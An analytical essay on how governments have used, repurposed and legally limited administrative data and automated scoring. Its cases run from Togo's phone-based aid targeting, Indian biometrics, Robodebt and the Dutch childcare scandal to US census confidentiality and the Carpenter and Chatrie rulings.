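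Whether these transfers count as repression depends partly on one's view of immigration enforcement. The administration says it is enforcing the law against people who have no right to stay, and its lawyers argued that the tax ruling would hinder law enforcement. Deportation overseen by a judge is also very different from the Dutch deportations. But the transfers clearly repurpose the records. People gave an address to pay tax or see a doctor, and ICE sought it to find and deport them.

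Repurposing records can also harm the service itself. The states suing over Medicaid told the court that each new violation made it harder to assure patients that their data were safe. If a mother stops taking her child to a clinic because she fears ICE will learn her address, the child loses care even if nobody opens the file. An official promise of confidentiality helps only if people believe it, as in Tanzania, where people avoided registering to vote because they feared a tax bill.

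### How much of this involved AI

Very little of the American data sharing is known to have depended on AI. The appeals court objected that the IRS procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review", but ordinary software can check whether a box contains five digits. The Medicaid data reached Palantir through a Microsoft Teams chat. ELITE shows agents addresses, but its role in the case doesn't establish that AI found them. The clearest reported use of AI against immigrants in this period is the review of student visa holders' social media under "Catch and Revoke", which relied on their posts rather than on service records.

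The older cases needed even less technology. Lentz worked with paper cards, and Rwandan militiamen checked identity cards by eye. AI adds little once a government has a clean list that records the relevant category.

AI could matter much more where the lists are poor. The IRS matched only 3.7 percent of the people ICE asked about. If better software had matched half of them, ICE would have received about 640,000 addresses instead of 47,289. Software could also guess a likely address for each person from other data, which would let ICE complete the form without identifying anyone by investigation. A court would then have to decide whether a guess meets the legal requirement.

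AI also means that leaving a sensitive category out of a register protects people less. The Dutch could protect people after the war by deleting religion from their cards, because a clerk could not easily recover it from the other entries. A model that compares names, birthplaces, family ties and addresses might infer a person's religion or ethnicity accurately enough for a persecutor who tolerates errors.

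## What automation has done in benefit and tax offices

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government of Togo wanted to pay its poorest citizens but didn't know who they were. The last census, from 2011, had no information on household wealth, and the country had no social registry, which is a list of households and their circumstances. The government therefore used phone records to infer who was poor. A government could similarly use names and addresses to infer people's religion and persecute them.

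### Finding poor people by phone in Togo

The scheme, called Novissi, began in April 2020 around the capital, Lomé. People dialled in from any mobile phone and entered their voter number, and the government paid those whose voter registration listed an informal occupation. About 510,000 people received money. Later that year the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended the scheme to the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, but could afford to pay only 29 percent of the people there.

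Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped the government to choose:

1. They ranked the cantons using estimates of wealth that another model had made from satellite images.
2. Interviewers phoned 8,915 subscribers in poor rural areas and asked about their households and possessions.
3. A model learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty in that sample.
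4. The model then scored other subscribers, and the government paid the people with the lowest scores among those who had registered.

According to *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), the phone companies' records showed who had contacted whom, when, and through which cell tower, and also covered mobile data and mobile money. A police force could use the same records to find out who had met a dissident.

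An exclusion error means denying a benefit to someone entitled to it, and an inclusion error means granting it to someone who is not. The table shows what share of the poorest 29 percent each method would have missed. The last method, a proxy means test, uses things an interviewer can check, such as the material of a household's roof, to estimate how much the household consumes.

| Method of choosing | Rural Novissi, 2020 | Hypothetical national scheme |
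|---|---|---|
| Informal occupation, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Proxy means test | Not measured | 37% |

In the rural scheme, the model identified the poor better than any method the government could have used, but it still missed more than half of them. In a national scheme, paying farm workers would have done slightly better than the model. The rural figures are also less certain than they look, because the phone survey did not measure consumption. Aiken and colleagues instead used a proxy means test to decide who was poor, and that test explains only about 48 percent of the variation in consumption.

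Most poor people dropped out before reaching the model. If 1,000 poor registered voters in the eligible cantons had done as well as the average person at each stage, about 400 would have tried to register and 288 would have succeeded, after four attempts on average. The phone records would have contained a match for about 210 of them, and the model would have selected 99. The model's mistakes would therefore have excluded 111 people, while the earlier stages would have excluded 790, whom even a perfect model would have missed. Women were at a particular disadvantage because only 33 percent of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 percent of rural men.

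*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which the payments improved recipients' food security and mental health. The researchers could not detect the same benefits from phone records. A model can therefore be good enough to rank people by poverty but still fail to show whether a payment made anyone less poor.

Targeting by phone records also lost 10 to 14 percent of its precision when the model or the records were about 18 months old, which cancelled most of its advantage over choosing recipients by area. A government that relies on phone records therefore has to keep paying for new surveys.

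Togo had paid $34 million to 920,000 people by September 2023, according to Cheney's *Lessons from Togo on using technology to improve lives* (2023). But for its next national scheme, which began in December 2025, it went back to an older method. Officials chose recipients with a proxy means test, according to Togo First's *Togo Begins Nationwide Cash Transfer Scheme for 700,000 Vulnerable Households* (2025). Togo First's *After Lomé Launch, Togo Expands Cash Transfers Nationwide* (2025) reports that they used census data and checked the results in more than 1,700 villages. The scheme probably covers 700,000 people rather than 700,000 households, because its reported budget of 3.5 billion CFA francs is enough for only 140,000 payments of 25,000 francs.

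This return to household data fits the evidence. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*) compared the methods in Bangladesh and Togo and again found proxy means tests the most accurate. But phone records are much cheaper, which matters most when a small budget must cover a large population. If a household visit costs $3 and the scheme has $5 for every household it screens, visits use up 60 percent of the money. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30 percent of countries' programmes.

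### Fingerprints in two Indian states

The difficulty in Togo was finding people, whereas officials in India often had the right names on their lists but stole the money. India's national job scheme promised every rural household 100 days of paid work a year, and local officials could claim wages for work nobody had done.

The state of Andhra Pradesh tried to stop this with biometric smartcards. Bank employees hired locally brought the cash to each village and checked the recipient's fingerprint before paying. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, worked with the state to randomise which of 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, got the cards first. After two years, the cards covered only about half of payments in those places, but the results were good:

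- Workers received their wages 5.8 to 10 days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment.
- Their households' earnings from the scheme rose by 24 percent, while the government spent no more.
- Leakage, the share of the money that never reached the workers, fell by an estimated 12.7 percentage points, or 41 percent.
- The share of households that had worked on the scheme rose by 7.1 points, apparently because officials now had to provide real work in order to claim wages for it.

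The fingerprint checks accounted for only part of these gains. Payments became faster throughout the villages that switched to the new paymasters, including for people without a card, but theft fell only among cardholders. Muralidharan and colleagues did not randomise which villagers got a card, so comparing people with and without one gives weaker evidence than the main result. The comparison suggests that people saved time because the cash was paid out closer to their homes, and lost less to theft because their identity was checked.

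Stricter identity checks went much worse in Jharkhand, where the state sells subsidised food through private ration shops. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) found that corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point.

In the randomised part of the reform, customers had to confirm their identity at the shop, usually with a fingerprint, against Aadhaar, India's national identity system. This alone did not reduce leakage, but it cut benefits by about 10 percent on average for households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card. In 2017 the state began to use the shops' electronic records to calculate how much grain each shop should have left, and it delivered less to shops with a supposed surplus. Leakage then fell, but many shopkeepers no longer had the grain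 that the records showed, and they passed part of the shortage on to their customers.

The state also cancelled ration cards it thought belonged to people who didn't exist. Close to 88 percent of the cancelled cards belonged to real households, according to The Wire's report of a survey by the same economists.

The economist Jean Drèze and his colleagues dispute the researchers' summary of the Jharkhand results. They say in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the period of adjusted deliveries was too short to change a diagnosis of "pain without gain". The disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give a brief fall in theft. "Pain without gain" is an accurate description of the fingerprint check by itself.

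The two states used similar technology, but Andhra Pradesh still paid workers who had no card, while a family in Jharkhand with no linked number could lose its food. The kinds of theft also differed, and a fingerprint makes it harder to record a day's work for someone who never turned up but can't show how many kilos of rice a customer carried home. Muralidharan and colleagues put built-in safeguards first in the policy suggestions they drew from both studies.

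Jharkhand stopped adjusting deliveries after a few months, but India's national government expanded its use of biometric identity, making Aadhaar-linked payment compulsory in the job scheme from January 2024. In December 2025, parliament voted to replace the job scheme.

### Visible pools and hidden profits

French homeowners have to declare a swimming pool because it raises their property tax. In October 2021 the tax administration began looking for undeclared pools in nine departments, using software from Capgemini and Google. A model outlined pools on aerial photographs, and the software compared their locations with the cadastre and tax files. An official checked each apparent mismatch before the office asked the owner to explain.

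By August 2022 this had uncovered 20,356 undeclared pools and brought in about €10 million, or about €490 per pool. French newspapers reported an early error rate of about 30 percent, with the model mistaking solar panels, among other things, for pools. The mistakes did little harm, because an official reviewed the model's detections and an owner who got a letter by mistake could reply that there was no pool. The administration later extended the search to the rest of mainland France and to undeclared buildings, which are harder to classify because a photograph of a roof doesn't show what is under it.

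The software found the pools, but the administration relied on the cadastre for the owners' names. It could also enforce the bills it sent, unlike Monrovia's administration, where most owners ignored a notice that included a photograph of their house.

A model can also help officials value property they can see. In Dakar, Senegal, *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026) compared tax assessments by officials with those by an algorithm. The officials undervalued the most expensive properties, so the algorithm made the tax fairer. The study attributes the officials' errors mainly to limited knowledge rather than favouritism. Taxpayers didn't mind whether a person or an algorithm had assessed them.

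The same country's tax inspectors were much better than an algorithm at finding businesses that were hiding income. Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, describe an experiment in which inspectors chose half of the year's audits and a risk-scoring formula chose the other half. The researchers had newly digitised records, including tax returns, customs data and government payments to firms. The formula's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47 percent less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

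The size of the gap is uncertain. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, another version of the paper (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), reports an 89 percent shortfall in detected evasion. Inspectors may also have put less effort into audits they had not chosen. But the results favour the inspectors in every version.

The formula was simple and didn't use machine learning. The researchers estimated that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, because the records lacked much of the information needed to detect it. For example, an inspector may know from experience which wholesaler deals in cash, but even a better model can't infer that from a customs file.

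Machine learning looks more promising where the records are better. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used the tax returns of all Italy's sole proprietors. They estimate that replacing the least promising tenth of inspectors' audits with ones chosen by a model, and keeping the rest, would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 percent. The estimate is calculated from past audits rather than a trial, so it doesn't account for inspectors who put off the audits a machine gives them. Together, the two studies suggest using a model to replace only the inspectors' worst choices.

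### Robodebt

The central calculation in Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple division, although the scheme is often cited as a failure of AI. People on unemployment and student benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held a total from each employer, often for the whole year. From 2016 the welfare agency, Centrelink, used software that divided the tax office's total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

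The method works for someone who earns the same amount all year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, a total of A$26,000, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. The software spreads the A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, which assigns her earnings of A$1,000 in each fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights, and she gets a bill for A$5,850 even though she owes nothing.

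Centrelink had matched its records with the tax office's for years, but its staff had investigated the mismatches, asking employers for payslips if necessary. The new system left that work to the recipients. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from several years before, it used the average. The saving came from no longer having staff check whether each debt was real. The agency went from about 20,000 checks a year to as many as 20,000 letters a week.

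Many people paid because they assumed the government's figures were right. Some of those who appealed won. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. But rulings at his level were unpublished and applied only to the case being decided. The government could have challenged them at a higher level, in a public hearing, but it chose not to and kept sending the same kind of bill to everyone else.

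The courts took even longer. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the agency recalculated her debt as zero, which left the judge little to decide. Deanna Amato's case succeeded that November, when the government conceded her debt was unlawful. Lawyers at the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging would conflict with the law.

A class action settlement in 2021 covered about A$1.8 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, for more than 400,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

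### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands did use machine learning, though it caused only part of the harm. The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but weren't told why those scores were high. Until 2018, one of the factors in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. This system was separate from SyRI, the risk-scoring programme that a Dutch court stopped in 2020.

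Officials, not the model, calculated what parents owed, and they read the law as not letting them scale the debt to the size of the error. If parents had received €12,000 and failed to pay €300 of their own share of the childcare bill, officials could demand the whole €12,000. They also refused payment plans to many parents whom they accused of deliberate wrongdoing, often with little evidence. Some families came under suspicion because investigators distrusted their childcare agency, so it isn't clear how many victims the model selected.

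Appeals failed in the Netherlands for nearly the opposite reason from Australia. In Australia, Carney interpreted the law correctly, but his rulings applied only to the people who had appealed. The highest Dutch administrative court, whose rulings guided every lower judge, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so even an accurate explanation of why the model had picked a family would not have reduced the family's debt. The tax administration also withheld documents that parents needed for their defence.

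The administration stopped using the model in 2020, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, and many were still waiting for full compensation.

### Moving the threshold

Benefit offices that use risk scores have to choose a threshold, just as police do when they score suspects. Suppose an office pays 100,000 people €10,000 a year each, and 2,000 of them aren't entitled to it. It stops the payments of everyone whose score reaches a threshold. The model is fairly good, but a lower threshold catches more people of both kinds:

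| Threshold | Improper claims stopped | Improper claims still paid (inclusion errors) | Entitled people cut off (exclusion errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 800 | 1,200 | 490 |
| 70 | 1,400 | 600 | 2,940 |
| 50 | 1,800 | 200 | 11,760 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 stops 600 more improper claims and cuts off 2,450 more entitled people, or about four for each improper claim. Lowering it from 70 to 50 cuts off 22 entitled people for each additional improper claim it stops. The ratio rises because the remaining improper claims look more and more like honest ones.

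The office's accounts could easily hide the payments it stops wrongly. If it counts every stopped payment as fraud prevented, it will report annual savings of €12.9 million at a threshold of 90 and €135.6 million at 50, and a minister who sees only those figures will want a lower threshold. The true savings are €8 million and €18 million, and the rest is money taken from people who were entitled to it.

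Now suppose the office keeps the same model and threshold, but a high score leads only to a check by a caseworker, while the payments continue. The office now pays for false alarms because it has to check every flagged case. At €100 a check, this costs about €1.4 million at the lowest threshold. If the caseworkers are accurate, the office stops €18 million of improper payments and cuts off nobody who is entitled.

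When an office stops payments on suspicion, other people bear most of the consequences of its mistakes, as they do when police detain everyone on a list of suspects. Effective appeals and compensation would make the office bear some of those consequences.

### When the same system helps and punishes

Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, focuses on who bears these burdens in six state and county systems. He argues that welfare software usually contains the means both to support people and to discipline them, and that the balance depends on the institution around it. He coded each system at two or three dates on factors such as the quality of appeals, the role of staff and who bears the consequences of false positives.

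He mainly contrasts Michigan with Los Angeles County. Michigan's MiDAS system, launched in 2013, looked for fraud in unemployment benefits. It could declare a person a fraudster with no human involvement and demand repayment plus a heavy penalty, and it falsely accused about 40,000 people. Victims had to go to the state's Supreme Court to establish their right to claim damages. In 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement, which would be about $500 each if divided among everyone falsely accused.

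Since 2021, Los Angeles County has combined records from several agencies to predict who is likely to become homeless, and its staff offer those people help. If the prediction is wrong, someone gets help they might not have needed. The system can't cut anyone's benefits, so there is nothing to appeal. Early assessments suggest it has substantially reduced homelessness, but Dedyaev notes that the results of the main experiment had not yet come out.

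Dedyaev thinks systems drift towards control because savings are easier to count than crises averted. New York's labour department claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion of unemployment fraud, but could not document the figure when state auditors asked for evidence. Alston and Carugati blamed a similar drift towards surveillance on laws that failed to keep up, but budget pressure could cause it even if the laws did keep up.

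The study's central finding is that the decisive factor is which side bears the burden of false positives. This is partly true by definition, because Dedyaev uses the same factor to tell support from control. The Michigan and Los Angeles systems also served different purposes, and a programme that offers help will harm fewer people by mistake than one that looks for fraud. Dedyaev coded all the cases himself and chose them to illustrate parts of his theory, so they can't show how common the drift is. A fairer test would compare two fraud systems, one that kept paying during an investigation and one that didn't.

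The cases show that some offices resist the drift. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model scores reports of child neglect, and staff see the score before they decide whether to investigate. Published figures show how often staff override the score. None of the features that Dedyaev coded changed during nine years of outside evaluations, critical journalism and federal scrutiny. The system did not become more punitive, but families gained no way to appeal a score.

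Washington State has a system that predicts which young people leaving foster care are likely to become homeless, and it used legislation to keep that system supportive. Laws passed in 2018 and 2022 committed the state to preventing homelessness among these young people, and the 2022 law added money to help them. The system's design document specifies which kind of error the state would rather make.

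## Whether legal limits have held

Washington State specified the purpose of its homelessness predictions in law. Legal limits are harder to maintain when a powerful agency wants the data for something else. Four older kinds of limit have faced that test: promises of confidentiality, rules that restrict data to one purpose, court rulings on whether an intrusion is proportionate to its aim, and warrants. The European Union has recently added bans on particular uses of AI.

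### The secrecy of the US census

A confidentiality statute bars an agency from telling other offices who gave which answers. It protects the accuracy of the statistics as well as the people who answer, because someone who expects a tax inspector to read the form has a reason to lie on it.

In the United States this protection began with businesses. Early in the twentieth century, the secretary of commerce and labor ordered the census director to open factory returns to officials who were investigating corporations. The director refused and the cabinet supported him, according to *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (2009) by Anderson and Seltzer, who had earlier reviewed the ten cases of abuse. In 1909 Congress made business returns secret by law. Individuals got no such statute, only a proclamation from President William Howard Taft promising that nobody could be "harmed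 in any way by furnishing the information required". Despite this promise, officials used answers from the 1910 census during the First World War to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft.

Congress extended the legal protection to individuals in 1929. Only sworn census staff could read the returns, and nobody could use the information to harm the person it described. The law held for a decade. In 1930 the Census Bureau refused to give the Labor Department a list of women living in Rochester, New York, and the attorney general backed the refusal. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, complained that the Census Bureau kept refusing his requests for information about people under investigation, one of them a Japanese American.

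In late 1939 the Justice Department drafted an amendment to open census returns to the FBI and military intelligence. The census director, William Lane Austin, led the opposition. The administration dropped the idea, fearing that people would refuse to answer the 1940 census and that the change would be unpopular in an election year.

Early in 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J. C. Capt, began working to repeal the protection within days of taking over. Anderson and Seltzer describe his campaign in *Discussion*. His first bill passed the Senate but stalled in the House. After the attack on Pearl Harbor he proposed an executive order, which also failed, and the budget director then kept the repeal out of a draft war powers bill. Capt finally arranged for a House committee to add it to the bill. Section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, which became law in March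 1942, let the commerce secretary give any census record to any agency that requested it in writing for use in the war.

The army could plan the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast without names, and it started before the law changed. Soon after Pearl Harbor, the Census Bureau copied the punched cards of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the country. Calvert Dedrick, one of its senior statisticians, reached the army's western headquarters a month before the Act, and the bureau produced special tables from the cards. Tom Clark, a Justice Department official at the headquarters, later remembered learning how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. The army's *Final Report on the Evacuation of Japanese from Certain Military Areas* (DeWitt 1943), which defended the removal as a military necessity, called the 1940 census "the most important single source of information"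 available beforehand.

Whether the tables were legal depends on how one reads the 1929 law. In *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, a statement to the federal commission on the wartime removal, Okamura argued that locking up some 120,000 people clearly harmed those who had filled in the forms. Vincent Barabba, the bureau's director in 1980, replied that the clause covered records that identified someone, not totals. No court decided the matter, and in practice the law protected names but not totals for city blocks.

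For decades the Census Bureau maintained that it had never released names. Its publicity cited a wartime refusal to give names to the War Department as proof that people could trust it. In 2007 Anderson and Seltzer presented evidence that it had released names, as Scientific American's *Confirmed* describes. On 4 August 1943 the treasury secretary asked who in and around Washington, D.C., had Japanese ancestry and where they lived, and the bureau supplied a list within seven days. The official reason was an alleged threat against President Franklin Roosevelt, but the accused man had made the remark 17 months earlier and was by then in hospital with schizophrenia. The bureau had no record of the request, but the researchers found the memos in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk. According to Fordham University, the bureau also gave the FBI information about other people, and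 all of this was legal under Section 1402.

The Washington list can't explain the mass removal, because the army had largely finished it a year earlier, and the records show no similar request for names on the West Coast. But the bureau's quick answer suggests it was used to such requests. Over 96 days in 1942, other agencies made at least 31, apparently for business data. Agencies were supposed to notify the government's statistical standards office only of requests for statistical information, so a request for a list of suspects could bypass the only office outside the Commerce Department that was tracking them.

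Section 1402 lapsed in 1947. *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (Anderson 2022) reports that Congress removed most of the remaining authority to release individual answers in 1976. Names in the census now have stronger protection than they had in 1940, although Congress could suspend that protection again. Small-area tables remain a weak point. After the September 2001 attacks, the bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans by ZIP code, and pointed out that the figures were already public.

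### Rules that tie data to one purpose

Purpose limitation is a legal rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another. In the United States, the rule grew out of a dispute over a computer centre that the government never built.

In 1965 a committee of social scientists found that 20 federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers struggled to use them or even find out what existed, so the committee proposed a National Data Center to bring them together. Its supporters wanted it only for research, Kraus (2013) explains in *Statistical Déjà Vu*. But the government's consultant, Edgar Dunn, wrote that "record association is the paramount need", and a system that links records for an economist can also assemble a file on one person for an investigator.

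Congress held four hearings in 1966 and 1967 on the danger that a proposed federal data centre posed to privacy, and the plan was dropped, according to *The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022). The plan was easier to oppose because no office yet depended on the centre. Its opponents stopped only the central store, however, and the paper notes that agencies went on to share and link far more data as the technology improved.

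The dispute also fed into the Privacy Act of 1974. The Act requires federal agencies to announce every system of records they keep on individuals and lets people see and correct their own entries. An agency may not disclose a record without the person's written consent unless an exception applies. The broadest exception covers any "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Each agency defines its own routine uses by publishing a notice.

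The Senate's bill would have created a privacy commission and let the attorney general or any aggrieved person sue to stop violations, according to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183*. The final Act created only a temporary commission to study privacy. People can sue for damages, but they have to show that the agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully, and in 2012 the Supreme Court limited those damages to financial losses.

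Within three years, the federal welfare department was comparing welfare rolls with the government's payroll to find employees who were claiming benefits improperly. Agencies defended such matching as a routine use. In 1988, Congress regulated the practice instead of banning it. Agencies now need a written agreement for many kinds of matching, and they must verify a match before they cut someone's benefits. The verification rule would have greatly helped the victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme. But the boards that approve the agreements are made up of the agencies' own officials, and the law exempts many matches made for tax or law enforcement purposes. When the administration began combining records in 2025, the strongest obstacles were stricter laws on particular files, such as tax returns, and lawsuits by states.

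West Germany's limit came from its constitution. The 1983 census law would have let officials correct the municipal population registers by comparing them with census answers, and pass individual records, without names, to ministries and local governments. The law forbade officials to use the comparison against anyone, but many people distrusted it and planned a boycott. On 13 April, two weeks before census day, the Federal Constitutional Court suspended the count.

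The Federal Constitutional Court's final ruling, *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), established a right to "informational self-determination", under which individuals in principle decide who may learn and use their personal data. The state can restrict this right only for an overriding public interest, under a clear and proportionate law with safeguards on how officials carry it out. The court wanted citizens to be able to know "who knows what about them, when and on what occasion", as quoted in Deutschlandmuseum's *Stop the census! Badge*.

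The judgment was narrower than its reputation. The court upheld the census questions and accepted that statistics can't be strictly limited to a set purpose, because nobody knows in advance what a table will be useful for. Census data therefore needed other protections, such as secrecy and the early removal of identifying details. The court struck down the register comparison and the transfers to other authorities, but let researchers receive records without names or addresses. The government held a revised census in 1987.

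The right has since faced harder tests. After September 2001, German police searched university files, population registers and the register of foreigners for young Muslim men who might be hidden terrorists. They apparently found none. In 2006 the court ruled that the police needed evidence of a concrete danger to run such a search, and that a general threat of terrorism was not enough. In 2023 it found that laws in Hesse and Hamburg gave the police too much freedom to analyse linked files with software. Hesse, which was using a Palantir system, rewrote its law and kept the software. The German limit has therefore lasted four decades and through an emergency, but the police had finished the post-2001 search years before the court ruled on it.

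### Weighing the intrusion

Courts in India and the Netherlands applied versions of a proportionality test to welfare systems and reached opposite results. In such a test, a court considers whether the state has a legitimate aim, whether the measure serves it, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion.

In 2010, India began enrolling people in Aadhaar, its biometric identity system, without a statute to govern it. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged the system in 2012, and parliament passed a law to govern it in 2016. In 2017 the Supreme Court held unanimously that Indians have a constitutional right to privacy. By the time the court ruled on Aadhaar in September 2018, more than a billion people had enrolled.

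Four of the five judges upheld the compulsory use of Aadhaar for welfare benefits and income tax. They struck down its compulsory use for bank accounts and mobile phones, as well as a clause that let private companies demand it under a contract. They also cut the time the authorities could keep records of identity checks from five years to six months. Opponents had argued that poor people were going without food because fingerprint checks failed. The majority thought the government should fix such faults without abandoning the system. The Jharkhand trial, whose results came out later, suggests that the judges underrated this harm.

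The dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole Act and ordered the government to destroy the data after a year unless parliament passed a valid new law. The majority left the database in place. In 2019 parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer agreed, and in 2025 the government opened it to more private uses.

SyRI, the Dutch system, combined up to 17 categories of records, including work, benefits, tax, debts, housing and education, and flagged residents of chosen neighbourhoods as worth investigating for fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague accepted the aim of detecting fraud but ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to reveal the risk model, so the judges could not check how it worked or whether it discriminated against people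 in poor districts. Officials also did not tell people when the system flagged them. The government did not appeal.

The results partly reflect what each court would have had to shut down. Officials had used SyRI in only a few places, and the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that the system had not uncovered a single case of fraud. Shutting down Aadhaar would have disrupted payments to hundreds of millions of people. The longer a system runs, the more services come to depend on it, which makes it easier to defend under a proportionality test.

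The Dutch ruling also applied to only one system and did not cover the tax administration's model for childcare benefits. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a bill that opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI". The law lets partnerships of public and private bodies pool data to fight crime and fraud.

### Phone records and warrants

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires police seeking a warrant to persuade a judge that they are likely to find evidence of a crime, and to describe what they want to search. In 1976 and 1979, however, the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect people's bank records or the numbers they dial, because they have voluntarily given that information to a company. This "third-party doctrine" covered more of people's lives as companies came to hold more of their data.

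The government's collection of telephone records shows how long a secret programme can avoid correction:

- **October 2001:** President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of Americans' calls in bulk, without a court order. Congress passed the Patriot Act, including Section 215 on business records, the same month.
- **May 2006:** The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved the bulk collection under Section 215.
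- **June 2013:** Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme. By then the court had renewed it more than 30 times under 14 different judges, as Alston and Carugati note.
- **January 2014:** A federal oversight board reported that it could not find one terrorist threat to the country in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the investigation.
- **May 2015:** A federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection.
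- **June 2015:** Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which left the records with the phone companies and made the NSA request them using specific search terms.

Judges on a secret court had supervised the NSA's programme for seven years before the public learned of it, but they heard only the government's arguments when they approved it. An ordinary court that heard both sides ruled that the law did not allow the programme.

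Even after the reform, the NSA received more than 434 million call records in 2018 under one of the new provisions. That year it also deleted everything it had collected under the new system since 2015, because phone companies had sent it records it had no right to hold. Congress let the authority expire in 2020. The 2015 Act did not require the NSA to destroy its older archive, but the agency closed that archive to its analysts at the end of 2015. This outcome is somewhat better than the ratchet argument predicts, although it took 14 years.

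Police had meanwhile started using phones to track people's movements. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine for the first time, by five votes to four. Police had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used. The Court held that police needed a warrant for seven days or more of such records. It did not rule on shorter periods or live tracking, and it allowed an exception for emergencies.

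### What *Chatrie* decided

In *Chatrie v. United States*, unlike in *Carpenter*, the police had no suspect. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in May 2019, they used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. About every two minutes, Google recorded the location of users who had switched on its Location History feature, to within about 20 metres. In several stages, it gave the police data on phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union, and then three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

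The Supreme Court ruled six to three on 29 June 2026 that the police had conducted a search. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains how Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion answered the government's two main arguments. The government said that two hours of data was too little to matter, but Kagan replied that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities. The government also said that Chatrie had chosen to switch the feature on. Kagan answered that people carry smartphones to use what is on them, so they do not give up their constitutional protection by accepting an app's terms.

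The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step, according to the Defender Services Office's *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026). It is still unclear whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all, or whether the ruling covers warrants for the names of everyone who searched for a certain phrase online.

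The ruling probably won't help Chatrie, because courts usually admit evidence if the police relied on a warrant in good faith. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that "not one iota" of the opinion would change the outcome. Police sent Google more than 11,000 geofence requests in 2020 alone, six years before the Court ruled. Google has since moved location histories onto users' own phones, so police could no longer get them from Google with a warrant like this one. But many other apps still collect people's locations, and the police will now normally need a valid warrant to demand those records.

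### Data the government buys

*Chatrie* does not settle whether the government needs a warrant to buy location records. The Court ruled on records that police "demand", and the case involved no sale. A defendant could argue that if people keep a right to privacy in records held by a company, a purchase violates it as much as a demand does. Kagan's opinion offers some support, since it rejects the idea that information shared with a company can be "freely passed on to the government", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes her. The government can reply that the Fourth Amendment restrains officials, not companies, and that officials do not compel a willing seller.

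The gap matters because agencies can buy so much data. Alston and Carugati cite research from 2022 showing that ICE had access to location data on drivers in cities with about three-quarters of the US population, and could use utility records to locate three in four adults. Commercial sellers supplied much of this data. An agency that bought data on that scale used to have more than its staff could read, but AI reduces the labor needed to read it. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon could use its access to commercial language models to surveil Americans.

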